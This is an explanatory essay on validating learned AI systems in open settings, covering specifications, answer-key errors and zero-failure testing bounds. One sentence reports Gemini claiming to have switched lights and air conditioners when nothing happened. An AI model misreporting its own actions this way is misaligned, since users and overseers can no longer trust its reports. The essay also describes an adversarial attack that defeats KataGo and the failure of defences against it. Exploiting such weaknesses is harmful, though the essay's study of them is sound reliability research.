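# Judging whether a learned AI system is reliable in open, uncertain settings

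## Why closed problems are easier to make reliable than open ones

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does what its users require, over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. The idea comes from machines, which wear out. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that in one sense a program has no reliability. It is either correct or incorrect against its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given output is correct. Failures are random because the program's surroundings determine which inputs it receives, and some inputs trigger a fault. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the probability of no failure in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if a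 voice assistant mishandles one command in a thousand and a household gives it 20 commands a day, its reliability over 30 days is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. This figure holds only for the mix of commands behind the one-in-a-thousand rate, so a household with different devices and habits of speech would have its own figure.

In a closed problem, the possible inputs and correct outputs are fixed, and people can state them in advance. Translating a C program into machine code and winning a game of Go are both closed problems. In an open setting, such as a home, clinic or street, new kinds of input appear, conditions change, and the right output is sometimes unclear. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour under all conditions.

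A learned probabilistic system gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data, rather than from explicit rules written by programmers, and its outputs are estimated probabilities or are based on them. A model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and fitting means setting those values from examples. Suppose a model has to match a spoken request to a device in a house. The parameters start out arbitrary. The fitting procedure runs the formula on a recorded request whose right answer is "lamp" and gets a probability for each device, say 0.2 for the lamp. A common error score is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, here about 1.6. The procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the score, makes the changes, and goes on to the next example. After many passes through the examples, the lamp may get 0.8, for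 a score of about 0.2. In use, the software either takes the most probable answer or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Language models draw each piece of their text at random in this way, so the same request can produce different replies.

This procedure includes no explicit rule about lamps. The examples constrain the formula only where they exist, and elsewhere the output is whatever the fitted formula happens to give. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) explains that conventional methods also assume that the categories and the data stay fixed between fitting and use. That assumption does not hold in an open setting.

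### What a closed problem provides

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into processor instructions. It handles a large subset of C, and its developers wrote a machine-checked proof that the core of the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

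Both the proof and the tests depend on the problem being closed. The proof needs a specification, and C has a published standard, which the CompCert developers turned into formal definitions. Proof is impossible where nobody has written down the requirements precisely. Yang and colleagues say this is why verification tools cannot catch many faults in ordinary compilers.

The tests need a known input space. The number of possible C programs is unlimited, but a grammar describes them all, so Csmith can generate programs at random from the grammar. These programs include odd combinations of features that hand-made test suites leave out. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour" in the standard, such as overflowing a signed integer, because the standard sets no correct result for a program that does one of these things.

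Testing also requires a way to tell whether a result is correct. Nobody could work out by hand what a random program of 80 kilobytes should print. But a valid program must give the same result under every correct compiler, so the testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a checksum. A disagreement meant that at least one compiler was at fault, and the majority result usually showed which. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. Finally, conditions are stable because the meaning of a program under a given edition of the standard does not change, so a test passed this year is still evidence next year.

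The testers found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code at least once, so a closed problem does not guarantee good software. CompCert's faults were in different places from the others'. Six wrong-code bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover, and another problem came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field. After repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 development version. That is strong evidence about wrong code and weaker evidence about other faults. A reply under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes later versions, 2.0 and 2.1, in which Csmith found cases where the compiler stopped on an internal error. The proof covers the code that CompCert produces, but does not guarantee that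 it will always produce code.

### How a home assistant loses all four

Gemini for Home is the voice assistant, built on a language model, with which Google is replacing its older Google Assistant. Plenty of the requests it receives have an obvious right answer. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* describes the repair of a fault that sent a command meant for one room to every device, which was plainly an error even without a specification to check it against. Other requests have no single right answer. In its release notes, Google (2026) suggests that users try "Make the living room a little warmer", but no specification settles whether that means one degree or three, and two people in the same room may disagree.

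The system also no longer has a defined set of possible inputs. No grammar generates everything it might pick up from a family, its guests and a television in the background. Since May 2026, users have been able to set automations to start when a camera sees something they have described, and Google's examples include a raccoon near a trash bin.

Correct behavior is harder to identify in open problems. Voting among several assistants would prove little, since their answers might all differ and all be reasonable. An assistant can also give a false account of what it did. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) recounts complaints from smartwatch users that Gemini claimed to have switched lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened, so a tester has to check the device as well as the reply. Cautious responses are hard to score too, because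 a clarifying question is sometimes the correct output and sometimes a nuisance. *Google Home update improves Gemini, fixes Nest camera issues* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a November change that lets Gemini ask such a question when several devices match the user's request.

Conditions are not stable either. Google ships changes every couple of weeks, and in May 2026 it moved the assistant to a new underlying model, Gemini 3.1, so a test from April was run on a system that no longer exists. Horne also reports that some drivers found Gemini suddenly rejecting in-car commands that had worked before.

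### Two separate causes

A home assistant uses machine learning and works in an open setting, so people may blame its failures on whichever of the two they already distrust. Rueß and Burton separate the difficulties caused by machine learning from those caused by the task and its surroundings. The second kind would remain whatever technique the engineers used. Four cases illustrate the difference.

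| | Closed problem | Open or changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | C compiler | Ariane 5 guidance software |
| **Learned** | Go program | Home assistant |

The Ariane 5 rocket, which used no machine learning, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. A unit that measured the rocket's orientation was still running an alignment routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Engineers had protected some conversions against overflow but not this one, reasoning that the value was physically limited or had a wide margin. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and the number exceeded the maximum. The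 unit shut itself down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit, running identical software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits.

The supplier had followed its specification, from which the project partners had jointly agreed to omit the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. Still, the setting was open only in a weak sense, because engineers could predict the new trajectory. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. Engineers testing a system for use in a living room have no such trajectory to simulate.

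A learned system can be unreliable even on a closed problem such as Go, where the rules fit on a page, every legal move is known, and counting the board settles who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning, and a search through future positions refines both estimates. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that human players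 see easily. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

*Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs that fall to the same attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. Newly trained attackers beat all three. One won 81% of games against the program trained for nine rounds, at a search setting well above the superhuman threshold, despite using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The results in *ResTNet* (2024) are more hopeful, as its network significantly lowers the attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. But that test used an existing attack program, and the defences Tseng and colleagues tried also held against attackers they had already faced.

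So a closed problem did not make a learned program safe. The rules determined which positions could occur, about 10¹⁷² of them, but not how often each would, and self-play had produced few of the ring-shaped ones. The closed problem did, however, make the fault easy to find. Because the score decides every game, Wang and colleagues could have a machine search for failures without a person judging each result.

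The switch from older voice assistants to ones built on language models is close to a natural experiment on learned systems in open settings, because the technology changed while the homes stayed the same. Tuohy (2025), in *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* for *The Verge*, found that the upgraded Alexa kept failing to run a coffee routine and gave a different excuse almost every time. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Tuohy that the older assistants were "template matchers" that spotted a keyword and expected one to three particular words after it. A language model accepts almost any phrasing but can misread it, and it can make another mistake when it then has to write an exact software command. This evidence comes from one home and two academics, and it is a year old in a fast-moving field. By late November 2026, Keverenge was reporting in *Gemini for Home gets faster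 responses, smoother chats, and more* that some users had warmed to Google's assistant as it got faster. None of these reports gives a failure rate, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

### The general argument

The case that learned systems in open settings are harder to validate can be put in four premises.

1. Confidence in reliability comes from proof, which covers every input in the specification, or from tests, which cover a sample.
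2. Proof needs a specification and a system whose steps a person or a proof checker can follow. An open setting removes the specification. A learned model, with its behaviour spread across a mass of fitted numbers, makes the steps hard to follow.
3. A test counts only if someone can tell a right output from a wrong one, and it carries over to use only if the tested inputs resemble the inputs in use. An open setting weakens both.
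4. Moving from tested inputs to untested ones takes a reason to expect similar behaviour. Someone reading hand-written code can see which inputs take the same path through it. A learned model offers no such view, and two inputs that look alike to a person may get very different treatment.

The same effort therefore gives less confidence in such a system, but the system does not necessarily fail more often. A learned assistant, for example, may do better than a hand-written one on requests that the hand-written one could not parse at all.

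The second premise has exceptions, since a proof checker can sometimes examine each output of a learned system even when nobody can follow how the system arrived at it. The fourth is more open to dispute. If inputs arrive in a steady stream and testers sample that stream at random, they can estimate any system's failure rate with ordinary statistics, without looking inside it. The premise matters when the stream changes, as it normally does in an open setting, or when an opponent chooses the inputs, as happened to KataGo.

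A more serious objection is that the comparison makes closed systems look better than they are, since they are reliable only because people kept their surroundings closed. This is largely true. Csmith leaves out the 191 undefined behaviours, but working programmers do not always manage to. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Google's Native Client project where a routine rewrite introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler, as the standard allowed, turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing. The old voice assistants were dependable for people who used the exact device names. Rueß and Burton make the same point about traditional safety engineering, which assumes well-defined operating conditions, deterministic behaviour, a human to fall back on, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. Ariane 5 failed because one of those assumptions no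 longer held.

If the objection is right, problems are closed because engineers make and keep them closed, and engineers can try to do the same around a learned system. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, did this in simulation by building 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices and a fixed list of what every device can do. The correct response to an instruction is then an exact set of device commands, or an error marker where the device or function does not exist, so a computer can grade every answer. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with four worked examples in its prompt, carried out 74% of instructions entirely correctly. Models have improved a lot since then, so the score is out of date, but it shows that a learned system still makes errors on a closed task, where they can be counted.

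Closing the task also tends to leave out useful requests. Li and colleagues started from exact device commands and had a language model write sentences to match them. A request to make the room a little warmer does not fit naturally into such a test because it has no single correct command, yet requests like that are much of the reason for putting a language model in the house.

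## Writing down what counts as a failure and where the system will be used

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, so you have to decide what to count before you can measure one. Someone has to state the task, the operating domain (the conditions under which the system should work), the outcomes that count as failures, and how serious each one is. The C standard defines much of this for a compiler, but the makers of a home assistant have to define it themselves.

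### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. The paper attributes the gap to the open setting, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The last cause matters because people make many decisions by judgement and never write down the rule. For example, a driver may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. A car that never crossed the line could cause a rear-end collision, but if the specification allows crossing, engineers have to define when it is allowed.

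Their medical example is AI Clinician, an advisory system for intensive care patients with sepsis. Doctors want it to help cure the patient, but its developers could only specify something narrower. The software uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels each for fluids and for drugs that raise blood pressure. It ignores the patient's history and anything missing from the electronic record. Even when working exactly as designed, it might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

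With machine learning, nobody has to write the rule by hand. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because engineers must now show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody has stated precisely.

The car industry has a standard for harm of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise without any fault in the electrical or electronic systems. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with those faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. In the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, the specification may have a gap, or the system may perform too poorly for the conditions, for instance by misperceiving the road. One example in the draft that ISO circulated in 2021 is a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. Ariane 5's guidance unit, which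 shut down as its specification required, is a similar case.

The standard also covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver believing a function is on when it is off. It excludes deliberate abuse, such as using a fake hand to fool a steering-wheel sensor. ISO is revising the standard, and the second edition was a working draft in July 2026.

### Turning an intention into a requirement

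In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) considers it infeasible to list the correct output for every input, except in the most trivial uses of machine learning. Engineers can still set limits on behaviour. For example, they can test the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" once they have decided who counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable.

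Burton writes such requirements as assumptions and guarantees. Let A mean that an input falls within the operating domain, and G that the system's output meets the requirement. Ideally G would hold whenever A does. Nobody can prove that for a realistic system, so the practical condition is

P(G | A) ≥ AC,

where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the requirement. Like the voice assistant's 55% reliability, this probability depends on the mix of inputs in use, which nobody knows exactly.

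The ISO draft suggests setting the criterion by deriving a tolerable accident rate from traffic statistics, or by comparing the system's effect with something drivers already cope with. For example, an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system can be compared to a gust of wind.

### A worked example

Suppose someone tells a home assistant, "Turn the lights off when everyone has gone to bed." Most people would understand this at once, but a precise specification would have to define almost every word.

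| Words | What they leave open | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "everyone" | Guests, a resident on a night shift, a baby who went to bed at seven | All residents who are at home |
| "gone to bed" | In the bedroom, lying down or asleep | No movement outside the bedrooms for 15 minutes |
| "the lights" | Night light, porch light, aquarium lamp, a bedside lamp in use | Living room, kitchen, hall and stairs only |
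| "when" | Tonight or every night, and whether a nap counts | Once a night, between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. |
| "off" | What happens if somebody gets up again | A lamp that a person switches back on stays on |

The decision about "gone to bed" is a small example of the semantic gap, because it replaces what the speaker meant with something a motion sensor can measure. If someone sits very still on the sofa while reading, they meet the definition and the light turns off, even though the sensor and the software both worked as designed.

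The operating domain might be a house with up to four residents, no overnight guests and nobody at high risk of falling. The power and home network must be on, and there must be a working motion sensor on the stairs and in every room except the bedrooms. Outside these conditions, the assistant leaves the lamps alone and sends a notice to a phone. This fallback works only if the software can detect that a condition no longer holds. It can check a sensor's battery, but it cannot recognise a guest unless a resident turns on a guest setting. Designers can easily foresee that residents will sometimes forget to do this, so they should count the resulting mistakes as failures.

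Failures then go into three classes:

- **Minor:** a lamp stays on all night. A 9-watt bulb left on for eight hours uses about 0.07 kilowatt-hours.
- **Moderate:** the living room goes dark while somebody is reading there.
- **Severe:** the stairs go dark while somebody is walking down them.

A tester cannot judge severity from the command alone, because switching off the stair lamp is correct in one situation and dangerous in another. The final state is not enough to judge it either, since the lamp might go off for ten seconds and come back on. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that record only success or failure. Such a test gives the same mark to a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project.

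Each class of failure needs its own limit on how often it can happen. A household might accept a minor failure one night in 20, a moderate failure one night in 200 and a severe failure one night in 100,000. The alternative is to combine the classes into one weighted score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Those weights would count four lamps left on the same as one dark staircase, which is plainly wrong for this house. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare, serious harm.

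The choice of operating domain can also distort results. Suppose the family keeps a record for 400 nights. The stated conditions hold on 380 of them, and the rule works on 376 of those, or 98.9%. On the other 20 nights, mostly with guests, it works on only eight. Overall, the rule works on 384 of the 400 nights, or 96%, and fails almost four times as often as it does within the operating domain. Narrowing the domain can raise the score without improving the system, so a report should also give the share of use that falls outside it. Narrowing also makes the system less useful, as Burton and colleagues point out about automated cars that drive only on certain highways and never overtake.

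### When the assistant should ask

An assistant should ask a clarifying question when the likely readings of a request lead to different actions and guessing is expected to cause more trouble than asking. Suppose it guesses that "the lights" excludes the child's night light, with a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess is ten times as annoying as a question, the expected annoyance is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for guessing and 1 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong guess is only as annoying as a question, as it might be for a hall lamp, the expected annoyance of guessing is 0.2, so the assistant should go ahead. The best time to ask is while the user is setting up the rule, because one answer then covers every night and a spoken question at midnight could wake the house.

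*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for customer-service and coding agents: they ask for confirmation only before actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking. This limits interruptions to about one turn in six. The rule suits an airline better than a home, where nearly every command changes something but most changes are easy to undo. For the lights, the assistant should ask about the night light, anything on the stairs, and any rule that would affect a guest or anyone who did not request it.

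### When competent people disagree

Some ambiguities remain after careful discussion. Burton and colleagues describe how doctors disagree considerably about the best treatment for sepsis, including how much to rely on fluids and how much on drugs that raise blood pressure. A test that records one doctor's choice as the right answer counts every doctor who disagrees as wrong.

A better method is to collect many labels for each item and keep them all. Nie, Zhou and Bansal did this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). In the main task, people judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Models of the time were almost always right where people largely agreed, but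 barely beat random guessing where people were most divided. Average accuracy over all the items would have hidden this difference.

Disagreement among labellers also limits how high a meaningful score can go. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and two possible labels, and the answer key for each item is the label that one randomly chosen person gave it. On 700 items, 95% of people choose the same label. On the other 300, people split 60 to 40. A system that always gives the more popular label will match the key on 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% of items on average, and no system can do better on average from the items alone. A second person labelling the same items would match the key about 79% of the time. A system that scores 90% has probably had access to the answers or picked up the habits of the people who wrote the key.

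A score above the level of human agreement is meaningful if the answer key is the majority of many labels, which is steadier than any one person's opinion, or if a later fact settles the matter, as when a biopsy shows which reading of a scan was right. Otherwise, testers can compare the system's probabilities with the spread of labels. Where people split 60 to 40, an output of 0.6 for the majority label matches them, while 0.99 is overconfident.

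When people label the same case differently, testers should find out why before keeping the disagreement. They can correct a careless mistake, or rewrite a vague instruction and collect the labels again. If people still disagree about whether "the lights" includes the porch light, the assistant has a good reason to ask.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer key can also be wrong. τ-bench tests how an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with software tools, handles requests from simulated customers. Graders compare the final state of a database with the state in the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues checked the airline and retail tasks and found keys that broke the benchmark's own rules. One retail key required the agent to exchange a product for an identical one, although the policy required a different option. One airline key required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight,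 although the customer did not want to change or cancel the booking and the policy allowed payment only after a change or cancellation. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page also lists tasks with dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

Errors were found in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main comparison of agents. They also ran all 50 to see how the errors affected the results. Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. Among the reliability measures, calibration improved the most. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

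Faulty answer keys can make a well-calibrated agent appear overconfident. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, states 90% confidence on each, and gets 90 right, so its calibration is perfect. If 20 of the tasks have keys that no correct answer can match, and the agent was right on 18 of those, its score falls to 72%. It then appears overconfident by 18 percentage points, although its behaviour has not changed.

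Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times and is wrongly marked as failing each time is still consistent. But such marking errors do lower consistency measures that count only successes. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often agents completed an airline task in all of five attempts, and found that this figure had been understated by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities.

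Some of the tasks removed from benchmarks as faulty were merely ambiguous. Cuadron and colleagues mention retail requests to "pay with the credit card" from customers with several cards on file. Real customers say such things, and a good agent would ask which card they mean. Leaving these requests out makes the score cleaner but also makes the benchmark easier. It is better to keep them and count a clarifying question as correct.

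### Signs of a bad specification

Several problems are visible before any large test begins:

- Two people read the same record of what happened and cannot agree whether it was a failure. Words such as "appropriate" and "normal" are often the reason.
- A system that does nothing passes. An assistant that never touches the lights will never darken the stairs, so the specification also needs a minimum rate of success.
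- The operating domain includes conditions that neither the software nor the user can check.
- Testers keep moving failures outside the operating domain after seeing them.
- The answer key contradicts the written policy, or has no way to mark a reasonable question as correct.
- Results pass the test but users reject them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would not accept half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs.
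- Nobody has revised the specification since people started using the system. Burton and colleagues expect engineers to keep amending it as they learn how the system behaves in practice, and each amendment can make earlier test results out of date.

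## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Once a specification limits how often each kind of failure may happen, a tester checks those limits by running the system and counting failures. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be, and the tester can calculate it before the test begins.

### The zero-failure bound

As with the voice assistant's month of commands, n independent trials pass without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, so a long clean run would be surprising if p were large. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would give the clean run a probability below 5%. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

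p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small, so the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%. Getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

The result is a 95% confidence limit, and the 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse, a tester who requires 30,000 trials without a failure will pass the system at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

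For the bedtime lights, checking the limit of one minor failure in 20 nights takes 59 nights without such a failure. Checking the limit of one moderate failure in 200 nights takes 598 nights, and checking the limit of one severe failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 nights, or 820 years in one house.

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. The tester finds the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of that many failures or fewer.

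| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

A short test often rejects a system that is reliable enough, as the last column shows. A system with half the maximum acceptable failure rate still fails the zero-failure test almost four times in five. A test that allows ten failures usually passes that system but needs nearly six times as many trials.

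The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone plans 30,000 clean trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,400. For a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this option raises the overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Starting again after each failure is worse, because if a team runs the whole test five times, with changes in between that don't improve the system, the chance of at least one clean run is about 23%.

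### How the assumptions break

Trials are not independent when they share a cause. Ten thousand homes could supply 300,000 nights in a month, but if one faulty update reaches every home on the same evening, those 10,000 nights are closer to a single trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for tests that come in groups, such as many rewordings of one request. The correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 30,000 requests come from 1,200 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The requests then count as about 8,800 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. The correction is only approximate, but positive correlation always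 makes a clean run weaker evidence.

The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. In the family's record, 5% of nights fell outside the operating domain. If all 30,000 clean trials come from ordinary nights, they put no limit on the failure rate during the other 5%. The overall failure rate could then be as high as about 5%, or 500 times the apparent limit.

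A reliability estimate from testing also depends on the system staying the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the record from before the repair gives no limit on how bad that fault might be. According to Littlewood, the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. Google changes its home assistant every couple of weeks, so a household that gives 20 commands a day would supply only 280 trials between changes. If none failed, that would be enough to show a failure rate below about 1%. This rule can be too strict for a small change to hand-written software, but retraining can alter any of a model's behaviour.

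Finally, a test counts only the failures that someone notices. If a checker catches only half of them, perhaps because it relies on the assistant's own account of what it did, n trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of about 6/n on the failure rate.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Aircraft control software may be required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 how long it would take to check this by running the software. A single copy would need more than a million years to accumulate that many hours, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years. The test would have to last at least that long, because 114 years is the expected wait for just one failure, which gives a very rough estimate of the failure rate. The zero-failure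 bound requires three times as long, about 340 years without a failure.

Fast testing helps only systems that act infrequently. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so a single flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could meet the same target in 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The lights rule acts once a night, so a simulator could run 300,000 nights at that speed in about eight hours. But the result would depend on how closely the simulated residents matched real ones, and something would have to judge every night's outcome, which often takes longer than running the test.

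Engineers also hope to estimate reliability by extrapolating from debugging. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, fit a curve, and use it to estimate the final version's rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed faults. The curve predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

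Testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues, because frequent faults show up first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these takes a great deal of testing and hardly changes the failure rate. In another project he describes, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average running time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

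### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they start, such as a careful development team, the success of similar products, or a proof of part of the code. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much such evidence could add to testing. They used Bayesian statistics, which represents existing knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

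If the prior contributes almost nothing, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. In the simplest version of the calculation, a more favourable prior has the same effect as b extra failure-free hours, so b + t₀ replaces t₀.

Earlier evidence can help when the target is modest. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and showing this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If earlier evidence is worth 1,000 trials, 2,000 remain. For the aircraft requirement, the hours credited to the prior plus the hours of testing (b + t₀) must reach about 10¹⁰. Ten thousand copies running for a year supply 88 million hours, less than 1% of that. The other 99% would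 have to come from the prior, and a belief that strong needs as much justification as the claim it is meant to support. Engineers also can't multiply the failure rates of redundant programs without showing that the programs fail independently.

### Driverless cars as a test case

Cars are a useful middle case because human drivers fail often enough for us to measure the rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

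That distance is enough only if the cars perform perfectly during the test. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion, because a small difference is much harder to separate from chance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no worse than the reported rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

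Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. It drove those miles as a public service, so the evidence came after release. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. The unrounded percentage implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58.

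Luck matters when the count is as low as 3. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An average of 8.8 crashes would produce 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.6 would produce 3 or more only 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by the human benchmark of 58 crashes gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, or 85% to 99% fewer crashes. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, although the interval doesn't account for mistakes in the benchmark.

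The figures for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but at the human rate, its 8.6 million miles there would have produced only about two such crashes. Average human drivers would have had no serious-injury crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Death rates are even harder to judge. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates the national rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. That rate implies about 3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Even a count of zero would be only borderline evidence of a lower death rate, since drivers at the national rate would have no deaths over that distance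 about 5% of the time, and at most one about 20% of the time. A fleet with half the national death rate would need to drive roughly 1.8 billion miles, enough for about 20 expected deaths at the national rate, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

The national rate is also a rough basis for comparison. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's estimates ranged from 0.38 deaths per 100 million miles in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. If we instead average the rates of the four states where Waymo reports mileage, weighted by its miles in each, we get about 3.5 expected deaths rather than the 3 from the national rate. Those state rates still include rural roads and motorways.

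### Objections to the comparison

Waymo pools crash data from every software version it has used without a driver. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but the pooled figure covers the service's whole history, so it could fail to reveal a dangerous new release for some time. Waymo's software recalls show that the versions do differ. Even if the latest release had driven 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be 0.15 per million miles, only about 30% below the human benchmark of 0.21.

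The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day, which matters because crash rates are generally higher late at night.

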